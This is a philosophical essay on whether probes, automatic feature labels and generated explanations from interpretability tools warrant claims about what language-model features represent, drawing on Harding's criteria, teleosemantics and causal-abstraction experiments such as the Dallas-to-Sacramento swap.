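# Whether representational content survives probes, automatic feature labels and generated explanations

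## What it means for a feature to represent a property, and what the tools report

Representational content is what a sign, a picture or an internal state stands for. The word "Paris" stands for a city, and the contour lines on a map stand for the height of the ground. Researchers who study neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, apply the same idea to the numbers inside a network. They say that one pattern of numbers represents French, another the Golden Gate Bridge, and another the suspicion of being tested. Most of these claims come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers can't see what a pattern represents by looking at the numbers, so they infer it with tools. Depending on the tool, the output may be a probability, a label of a few words, or several paragraphs of English. The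 question is whether such an output is good support for a claim about what the pattern represents.

### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation for each token. The list works as a running sum to which each layer adds its result, so information can persist from one layer to the next (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

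An activation usually has thousands of entries. It is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a fixed list of weights, one for each entry. How far an activation lies along a direction is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its weight. For example, the activation (2, 0, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. Researchers look at directions rather than single entries because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite representations that no single direction captures.

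A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They choose the property in advance, collect activations from examples that people have sorted by that property, and fit weights that separate the groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, learns one direction and a threshold.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without a property chosen in advance, to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit has its own direction. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used about 131,000 units for each layer of a small Llama model. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few units, and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that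 it would equally reward units that people can't interpret. After training, a language model usually reads the passages on which a unit is most active and writes a feature label, a short description of what they have in common. A second model may then score the label by using it to predict where the unit is active.

A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn an activation into text, called a generated explanation. Some verbalizers answer questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that writes a free description, from which a companion model tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that the explanations sometimes contain invented details and reports that the company's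 researchers read them for themes rather than for single claims.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed line is the vehicle and the course of the river is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the distinction to neural networks, where the vehicle is something like a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the content is an object, a property, a relation or a whole fact. They complain that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both.

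The habit of using "feature" for both a part of the network and a property of what it represents goes back to some of the field's best-known papers. An earlier post by Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. The same paper describes neurons recognising "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. Newer definitions still differ in this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to concepts, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations encode.

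Some definitions also build in claims that experiments should test. Barez and colleagues define a feature for a concept as a structure whose activation predicts the concept and causally affects its expression. Calling a direction "the French feature" in their sense therefore already claims that it predicts French and affects whether French is expressed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature geometrically, as a subspace of the activation space, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. The geometric definition is safer here because it leaves that disputed question open. Below, "feature" always refers to a vehicle, such as a direction or a sparse autoencoder unit, and "property" refers to what it supposedly represents.

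Finding a vehicle does not establish what it represents. Carrying information is not enough to settle the question, though one old idea is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. But a state carries information about too many things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cells' activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture, and correlation alone gives no reason to choose one of these as the content. Nor can correlation alone identify errors. If a feature is high on French and occasionally on Catalan, it can be interpreted as representing French with occasional errors, or as representing "French or Catalan"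 without error.

### From a French direction to a sentence about the user

An invented example shows how claims about a feature become stronger. A researcher runs a few thousand passages through a language model and finds, in a middle layer, a direction along which French passages score about 8 on average and passages in other languages score close to 0. So far, this is only a fact about the sample. Features of this kind exist in real models. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked sparse autoencoder units by their mean activation on one language minus the mean over the others. They used parallel translations into ten languages, and for most of the ten, a single unit scored well above the rest.

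Next the researcher trains a probe for French on activations from the same layer, and it sorts new passages with 99 per cent accuracy. The researcher can now claim that the layer's activations contain enough information to tell French from other languages in text outside the original sample. This is still a claim about what an outside observer can extract. The probe might rely entirely on accented letters or the frequency of "le" and "de", and the model's later layers might not use the pattern at all. Joshi and colleagues make a parallel point about a model's refusal to comply with a request. If activations predict refusal, that justifies saying refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. The probe's learned weights also need not match the direction the researcher started from.

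A labelling model then reads the passages that score highest on the original direction and writes "French text". Anyone who accepts this label is making a claim about the feature itself and choosing it over other labels, since "accented letters", "Romance languages" and "French words" would also have fitted many of the same passages. Real features leave plenty of room for other labels too. Deng and colleagues put Spanish sentences before French nouns in Gemma 2 2B. The French feature activated less on the nouns than when they appeared alone, and the Spanish feature activated more. The nouns had not changed, so "French words" would be a poor label, and "French words in a French context" a better one. In six layers of the model, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the two top-ranked Spanish features.

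A label can also miss the property that researchers selected the feature for. Andrylie and colleagues selected units that were often active on one language and less than half as often on any other. The automatic label for one English unit describes conversational fragments, and the label for another describes the numbers, dates and punctuation of formal prose. Neither label mentions English, probably because the labelling model had read active examples that were all or nearly all in English, so the language did not stand out. Both labels may describe those examples accurately, but a reader who had only the labels would not learn that the units were specific to a language.

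Last, a verbalizer receives an activation from a French message and produces the sentence "the model thinks the user is French". Unlike the label, which describes a text, this sentence describes a person. It may also be attributing a nationality rather than a language, and many Belgians and Senegalese write in French. The sentence also attributes a different kind of content to the model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates concepts, such as *French*, from propositions, such as *the user is French*, and separates both from attitudes, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or merely supposing it. He gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, but which may be representing *Don't kill humans*. Similarly, a high value on a feature for French text doesn't establish which proposition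 the model has formed, if any, or what attitude it takes to it.

A Spanish lawyer might tell the model her nationality and profession, paste in a French contract and ask for a summary. Activation along the direction would be high on the contract, the probe would correctly output "French", and the feature label would fit, but the generated explanation's sentence about the user might well be false.

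Activations carry information about writers that goes beyond the language of the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took English essays by people with nine different native languages and asked Qwen3-8B, in 32 different wordings, to name the writer's native language. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from a verbalizer's explanations of a few activations than from the essay itself. Every essay was in English, so the language of the text could not give the answer away. This is evidence that the explanations can convey a property of the writer, but accuracy scores don't show whether the model held a belief about the writer.

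The closest real match to the French sentence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The generated explanations described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. These findings support the claim that the activations carried information about the coming language early on. They are much weaker evidence that the model had a belief about the user, since the same faulty examples could teach a model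 to prepare a Russian reply without representing who was asking.

### Two questions about transfer

Saying that content survives a tool can mean two things. It can mean that the tool's output itself has the feature's content, so that the label "French text" represents French text because the feature does. It can also mean that the output warrants the claim about the feature, giving good reason to believe that the feature represents French text. A claim transfers through a tool if the tool's output still warrants it.

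The label "French text" gets its meaning from how English speakers use the words. If someone attached it to a feature for tax law, it would mean the same thing but be false of that feature. The same goes for probes, where "French" is the name the researcher gave to one set of training examples. Whether a label is true of its feature remains in doubt, and most of the available evidence bears on that question. Truth alone is not quite enough for transfer, because a labelling model that guessed at random would sometimes name the right property, and its label would still give nobody a reason to believe the claim.

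The first question is a little harder to settle for generated explanations. A verbalizer takes the activation as input, and if a companion model can rebuild the activation from the text, one could argue that the text inherits the activation's content. But a person who reads "the model thinks the user is French" draws conclusions from what the sentence means in English, and those conclusions are sound only if the sentence, with that meaning, is true of the model.

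Four views differ on what would warrant the claim that a feature represents a property. Harding's, as summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires that the feature carry information about the property, that the model use this information, and that misrepresentation be possible. Only Harding's view includes the last condition. A causal-role view holds that a component has its content because of what it does in the model's computation. A more sceptical view treats feature labels as researchers' descriptions and, unlike the other three, denies that the model holds ready-made content for them to match. The reconstruction view holds that a text carries an activation's content if a second model can rebuild the activation from the text. Unlike the first two views, it does not depend on how the original model uses the activation.

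## The view that representation requires information, use and the possibility of error

Many philosophers of cognitive science accept information, use and the possibility of error as conditions on representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these conditions into experiments on language models. She offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a finished definition, but thinks researchers can in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

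In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, BERT, an early language model from Google, has been trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation is true only if some part of the model represents words' parts of speech and, in this case, represents that of "waltzes" incorrectly. Harding's framework specifies what evidence the researcher would need to support the explanation.

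### Information, and the split between encoder and decoder

Harding divides the model at a chosen layer. Everything up to that layer is the encoder, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and everything after it is the decoder, which turns h(s) into the output. The task D is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The pattern of activations h(D) is the set of h(s) for all of those inputs. A property Z is a set of labels, such as "noun" and "verb", and each input has a true label.

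Harding treats the whole pattern h(D) as the vehicle. An observer can learn nothing from a single activation without knowing how it differs from the activations that other inputs produce. A direction, such as the French direction in the earlier example, is one way of reading the pattern.

The pattern bears information about Z if a researcher can train a successful probe, meaning one whose average error on new inputs is below some threshold. The justification comes from information theory. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z|h) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that activations carry about the label is the difference:

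I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is at least H(Z|h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry a minimum amount of information about Z. For example, if half of all passages are French, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about whether a passage is French.

### Testing use by removing information

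A researcher can test whether the model uses the information by removing it and checking whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows how the decoder extracts information about parts of speech, or whether it does so at all, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the decoder. She admits only successful probes that could plausibly extract the property in a similar way to the decoder, such as linear probes that are no larger than necessary.

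An "ablate" intervention then changes the activation so that every admitted probe for Z becomes less certain of its prediction, while every admitted probe for any other property predicts almost exactly what it did before. The model uses the information about Z on a given input if this change makes the output worse "in an expected way".

That last clause matters because an intervention can worsen a model's output for reasons other than the loss of the information it was meant to remove. Harding takes an example from a referee, in which a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural leaves the two at 50 per cent each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the intervention has changed the tense and the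 output may be worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

### Testing for error by correcting it

A "correct" intervention repairs information about a property Z, whereas an "ablate" intervention removes it. The repair moves every admitted probe's prediction of Z closer to the true label and leaves predictions of other properties unchanged. An activation misrepresents Z if this repair improves the output in an expected way.

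For the rejected sentence, the researcher would shift the activation until the probes' output for "waltzes" moved towards "noun". If BERT then gave a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this would support the explanation that the model had represented the word as a verb. If the judgement did not improve, the explanation would fail for that layer, though the error might be elsewhere in the model. A single confirmed case is enough to meet the third criterion, which requires only that error be possible. Harding also distinguishes misrepresentation from the absence of a representation. If the pattern carries no information about parts of speech, it doesn't represent them at all.

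### When removing one property damages another

Existing methods only approximate these interventions. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a widely used one, iterative null space projection. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the part of each activation that the probe uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until linear probes can no longer predict the property. Harding objects that this method does nothing to preserve the activation's information about other properties.

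For example, if the probe for Z reads the direction (1, 0), the probe for another property Y reads (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 1), then the score for Z is 2 and the score for Y is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Deleting the direction for Z leaves the activation (0, 1), which lowers the score for Z to 0 but also lowers the score for Y to 0.8. If the model then performs worse, the cause could be the loss of Z or the partial loss of Y. Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions.

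The method can also miss a property that a model uses. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a non-linear probe could still recover a property after the procedure, so a model may still be using the property even if its output doesn't change.

Another common technique replaces the activation with one from a second sentence that differs only in the property of interest. This works for carefully matched sentences, but it assumes that the model represents the property correctly in the second sentence. A researcher who wants to know whether the model misrepresents "waltzes" can't assume that. Harding instead suggests adjusting the activation in small steps and penalizing every change in the predictions of probes for other properties, but she doesn't test this.

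### Why a correlation cannot be wrong

The hypothetical feature that was high on French and occasionally on Catalan fitted two descriptions, one under which it made errors and one under which it didn't. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that is normally caused by dogs but sometimes by a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so it is correct in both cases and can never be incorrect.

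The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the problem to interpretability. An image model might have a direction for horses that also activates strongly on a picture of a cow at night. The model may have mistaken the cow for a horse, but a researcher who relies on correlations will conclude that the direction responds to two things. The method has no way to express the possibility that the model made a mistake.

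The best-known solution, teleosemantics, appeals to function. In the version that the dialogue attributes to Ruth Millikan, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping has failed at it. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating horses because it was selected for indicating them. When a cow sets it off, the state is wrong because it has malfunctioned. For Millikan, a signal's content depends on its consumer. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the example of a monkey that responds to another monkey's call. In Harding's set-up, the decoder takes the consumer's place.

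Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018) allows functions to come from sources besides evolution, such as learning from feedback. On this account, a component can represent a property when its correlation with the property helps explain how the system performs a task, provided that evolution, learning or another process has stabilised the system's disposition to perform it. Landau and Keren take this to mean that a language model's lack of an evolutionary past need not prevent it from having representations.

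A state's function narrows down what it could represent, but not always to one thing. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a bird that has learned to catch flies. During learning, the state that controls its pecking correlated to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which were connected with getting food. Buckner prefers to identify the state's content as whatever it would come to track more closely over time as the bird corrects its own errors. If a theory instead required the state to correlate perfectly with its content during learning, the bird could not have made a mistake while it learned.

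A commenter on the dialogue rejects history altogether and looks at what an observer goes on to predict. If the observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse and it reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer expects either animal with equal confidence, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe the content. This is close to Harding's test, which also depends on how later processing treats the activation.

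### Where a component gets its function

Harding avoids the dispute over functions by choosing the task herself, and she accepts that this makes representation relative to a task. This is convenient for a single experiment, but whether an activation counts as wrong can then change with the task the researcher chooses. Anyone who wants to say what a feature represents without adding "for this task" needs a reason to prefer one task over the others.

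Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the internal states of some language models get their content from their causal history, including fine-tuning guided by human ratings. On this approach, a state has the function of carrying certain information if training selected it because it carried that information.

Iwan Williams argued for a different source of functions in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper presented at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's annual meeting in July 2026. Etiological functions come from a thing's history. Williams points out that AI systems are artefacts, and proposes that their functions come from the purposes for which people design, deploy or use them. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to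 predict text. The function of a component inside it is whatever the component does to help the chatbot answer those questions.

Williams argues that a part's function depends on what it contributes to the purpose of the whole, even if nobody understands the part. This is a reply to the objection that engineers can't have intended what most components of a neural network do, because they don't know what those components do. Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but on Williams's view forming them was still the minerals' function because it contributed to the durability the Romans wanted.

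Both approaches allow for error, since a component can fail at either kind of function. Williams's main argument for deployment is that it fits the aims of interpretability researchers, who usually want to know why a model fails at the job people give it now.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives a case that shows how far the two can diverge. In that earlier paper, Williams still used training history to decide what counts as success. Suppose a model has learned only to predict text, a company deploys it to answer factual questions, and one of its features leads it to complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it, and people go on writing "Warsaw".

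If the feature's function comes from training, the simplest reading is that it represents "Warsaw" as the usual next word, which is still correct. If its function comes from deployment, it represents Warsaw as the capital of Poland, which is now wrong. Harding's "correct" intervention would also give opposite results depending on the function, because shifting the activation towards Kraków would improve the answers to users' questions but worsen the prediction of text.

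The two accounts should agree more often about a fine-tuned chatbot, because raters and users both tend to want true answers. They would disagree again if the raters had rewarded answers that merely sounded confident.

Each account has problems. A tourist can ask a model questions about geography, and a novelist can use the same model to write dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. If purposes fix functions, either the feature's content changes from one user to the next or somebody has to decide whose purpose counts. Training history is the same for every user, but outside researchers seldom know it in detail, and it may have little to do with the failure they are trying to explain.

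### Texas or the word "Texas"

The Polish case also raises the broader question of whether a model that has only received text represents Texas, or just the word "Texas" and the words that tend to appear near it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended the second answer in 2020 with a thought experiment about a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the telegraph messages. The octopus could send a plausible reply about coconuts, but it has never come across one and, they argue, has no way to connect the word with the thing.

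Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. In a later summary of their argument for the Brains Blog, they set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and it must have been selected because it carries that information. Text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it, and most people know about quarks and ancient cities through similar chains. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy meets the second, since an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is. They add, more tentatively, that predicting text might be enough in some domains. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board.

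Others doubt that training on text can make a model's states represent the world. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even if a model builds an internal model of the world, the correctness of its states depends on how well they help it model its training data. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that gives each word a list of numbers, and concludes that these lists describe the contexts in which words appear. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics became credible through its application to animals that feed and flee, and loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. Coelho Mollo, now more cautious too, warns in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that training may select for states that track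 human descriptions of the world, in which case a model's states would represent those descriptions.

Probes help less here than they seem to. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to read the approximate coordinates of places from a Llama-2 model's activations, and took their results as evidence that the model had learned more than surface statistics. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis on nearly 40,000 of the same places using static word vectors. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word.

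The static vectors explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in coordinates, against 88 to 91 per cent for the Llama-2 probes. Most of the language models' advantage came from putting places in the right country, which richer associations between words might also achieve. Barenholtz also tested vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which give places with the same name separate vectors, and these did as well as Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. A probe that locates Texas is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the state rather than the word. It isn't evidence that the model represents only the word either, and Barenholtz's comparison doesn't include experiments on what causes the model's behaviour.

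### The answer from structural correspondence

Some philosophers think a set of internal states can represent part of the world by mirroring its structure, as a map does. Rats have brain cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. This pattern of activity mirrors how the places are arranged, and a rat may use it to plan a route. A language model's activations for place names could form a similar map, with Texas closer to Oklahoma than to Maine.

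Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity could by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids. A correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it, which means that later processing is sensitive to the internal relations and the system's success depends on how well they match the external ones.

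Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of the required sensitivity. Certain models turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to an activation. When the researchers added the same vector while a model was about to name another country, the model often named that country's capital instead, such as Beijing for China. In other cases the right capital only moved up the model's ranking, and in 37 per cent of cases nothing changed.

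It is harder to establish whether success depends on a match with the world, because word statistics mirror the world too. Williams suggests looking for cases where word statistics and the world differ. Writers probably pair Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word pairings instead, and compare how much each change helps. The same could be done for Texas, using physical distances and the words that tend to appear near "Texas". But the researcher would need to decide what counts as helping, which depends on the earlier dispute about function. Helping would mean more probable text for a model that only predicts text, and truer answers for a model fine-tuned on accuracy.

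Chen and colleagues came close to running this experiment in 2023. They shifted the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and two models became clearly worse at naming the country each city was in. Williams finds the result suggestive but incomplete, because the researchers scored the models on geography when they had learned only to predict text, and never tried the rival adjustment based on word pairings. Until someone tries that adjustment, the correspondence with real geography is only a possible explanation of the models' success.

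### What the view implies for each tool

A successful probe meets only the first of Harding's criteria. To establish that a layer represents French, a researcher would also have to show that the model uses the information the probe detects and that the activations can misrepresent French. Showing use requires interventions of the kind discussed in a later section.

Feature labels have a different weakness, which is that they record what a feature correlates with but not what its function is. The usual scoring method makes this worse because it rewards labels for predicting the feature's activity. If a feature has the function of detecting French but sometimes misfires on Catalan, the label "French or Catalan" will score higher than "French", even though "French" describes the content more accurately. When a feature responds to two unrelated things, researchers should consider that one of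 the responses may be an error by the model.

A generated explanation can be wrong in two ways, which researchers need to distinguish. If the explanation is "the model thinks the user is French" and the user is the Spanish lawyer from the earlier example, the verbalizer may have misreported what the model represents, or it may have correctly reported the model's mistake. Comparing the explanation with the facts about the user can't separate these cases. In Bazzani and Mossing's test with native languages, for example, a faithful report of a model's mistake would have counted as a failure. To confirm such a report, a researcher would have to correct the supposed mistake in the activation and see whether the model's replies to the lawyer improved.

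### Whether anyone can test the conditions

The main practical objection to Harding's conditions is that no experiment can meet them in full, because they refer to every plausible probe for the property and every other property that the activation might carry information about. The effect of an intervention in an early layer may also be hard to interpret, because so much computation happens between that layer and the output.

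Harding replies that the conditions describe an ideal, and that experiments support a claim more strongly the closer they come to it. Training extra probes takes little compute because it requires no further runs of the large model. Researchers can control only for properties that appear in a plausible rival explanation, and compare their intervention with a random one of the same size. They can also choose inputs that have one property but not the other, and for early layers they can measure the effect on the next layer instead of the final output. If no intervention can separate two properties, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents.

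This reply works well when researchers know which rival properties to test. Someone who suspects that the French direction really tracks accented letters can test it on French sentences without any. The reply is weaker for properties that nobody has thought of, and Harding expects some of these to match no familiar concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly alien to people.

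More probes won't settle which task to judge a model by. That choice can determine whether the model is right or wrong in a claim about the capital of Poland. It hardly matters for the French direction, because a model needs to track a passage's language both to predict the text and to answer a user.

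## The view that a component's causal role fixes its content

Harding's use condition requires that a model's output depend on the information in an activation. The causal-role view also determines the content of the activation by what that information does between input and output. A researcher starts with an algorithm that could explain the model's behaviour, such as "find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital". The algorithm has a variable for the state. If some part of the model has the same causes and effects as this variable has in the algorithm, that part represents the state.

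Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop the view in detail in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They take for granted what the inputs and outputs represent, and use causal role to assign content to the steps in between. They don't claim that causal role is all there is to content.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Researchers can write both a neural network and an algorithm in this form, though the network will have far more variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by holding the variable at a chosen value.

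An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if interventions on the two have matching effects. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and let τ translate states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The requirement is then:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the change into those terms and running the algorithm. This requirement is stricter than matching outputs, because two different algorithms can give the same output for every input.

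The usual test is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies an activation, and pastes it into the same place while the network processes another input. The hypothesized algorithm predicts the resulting output. Researchers report how often the network's output matches this prediction, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

### The same-or-different task

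Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. In one version, a child sees two shapes and then two faces, and has to judge whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the items match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise.

One algorithm for the task has a variable for whether the shapes match and another for whether the faces match. It then checks whether these two variables are equal. An interchange intervention on the faces variable works like this:

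| Run | Shapes | Faces | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | same | different | no |
| Second input | different | same | no |
| Original input, with the faces variable copied from the second | same | same (copied) | yes |

The answer changes to "yes" even though each input produces "no" on its own, so the intervention can't have worked by copying the second input's answer.

Geiger and colleagues also build a small network by hand that implements this algorithm. Its inputs x3 and x4 stand for the two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. One hidden unit computes x3 − x4 and another computes x4 − x3, and both replace negative results with 0. If the faces match, both units are 0; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. The faces variable therefore corresponds to whether the two units are equal, and copying both units between runs has the effect shown in the table. On the causal-role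 view, the pair represents whether the faces have the same expression, but neither unit does so alone.

In an earlier study of networks that learned the task from examples, Geiger and other colleagues found no set of individual units that matched the algorithm's variables. They did find a match after rotating the activation space, which means the variables corresponded to directions in that space rather than to individual units.

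### Where error comes from

Geiger and colleagues point out a difficulty with calling a network's error misrepresentation. Suppose a trained network follows the algorithm on almost every input, but one pair of different faces puts it into the state that normally goes with matching faces, and it answers wrongly. It seems natural to say the network has misrepresented the pair. But a researcher could write a second algorithm that is identical except that it treats this pair as matching. The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, and under it the network has represented the pair correctly.

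The disjunction problem arises here for algorithms as it did for labels. To count the case as an error, a researcher has to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this algorithm may predict behaviour on new inputs better because it is simpler, or that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as a mistake and correct it, as in Buckner's account. Both reasons are sensible, but neither comes from the component's current causal role. The view therefore explains what a component represents better than it explains when the component is wrong.

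### From Austin to Sacramento

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

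The researchers first built a replacement model, a more readable imitation of Claude. Its main part is a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This network resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of some of Claude's layers. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at text that activated it, and grouped related features by hand into clusters such as "Texas". They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributed to other features and to the answer. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

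The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They had finalized the labels and clusters before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" cluster, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed a cluster labelled "say a capital", Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

For the main test, the researchers ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a cluster of "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" cluster and activated the "California" features, Claude output "Sacramento".

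### What the swap shows about the label "Texas"

The result is good evidence that the cluster affects which state's capital the model names. Damage to the model could have produced any wrong answer, but the model named the capital of the state the researchers had swapped in. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

The swap doesn't show that "Texas" is the only label that fits. The cluster might represent the state, or it might be a narrower cue that matters only when the model has to name a capital. The experiment also doesn't settle the earlier question of whether the model represents Texas or just the word "Texas", because "Sacramento" goes with "California" in text as well as on the map.

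The swap also differs from a strict interchange intervention, which pastes in only values that the network has produced. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and they had to activate them more strongly when the inserted place was not a US state. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues made Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, but only by activating the synonym features at six times their natural strength. At that strength, a feature may have effects that it never has in ordinary use.

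A swap can also reveal something that a label based on text examples would miss. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the features that tracked the language of the prompt. Claude still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language. A labelling model would probably call such features "French text", but their causal role suggests that they also help to set the language of the reply, which usually matches the language of the prompt but need not.

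### The limits of a replacement model

Šekrst and Geld think the Dallas experiment is the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the researchers observed the effect in Claude. If the replacement model had been a badly inaccurate description of the computation, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared. But the features the researchers manipulated belong to the transcoder. Although the swap changed Claude's answer as predicted, the patterns they added and removed may not be units in Claude's own computation.

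*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one that also matches its internal steps. The replacement model does neither fully. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

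Correction terms can make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly for a single prompt, but the two models may still reach that output in different ways. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more and more in later layers.

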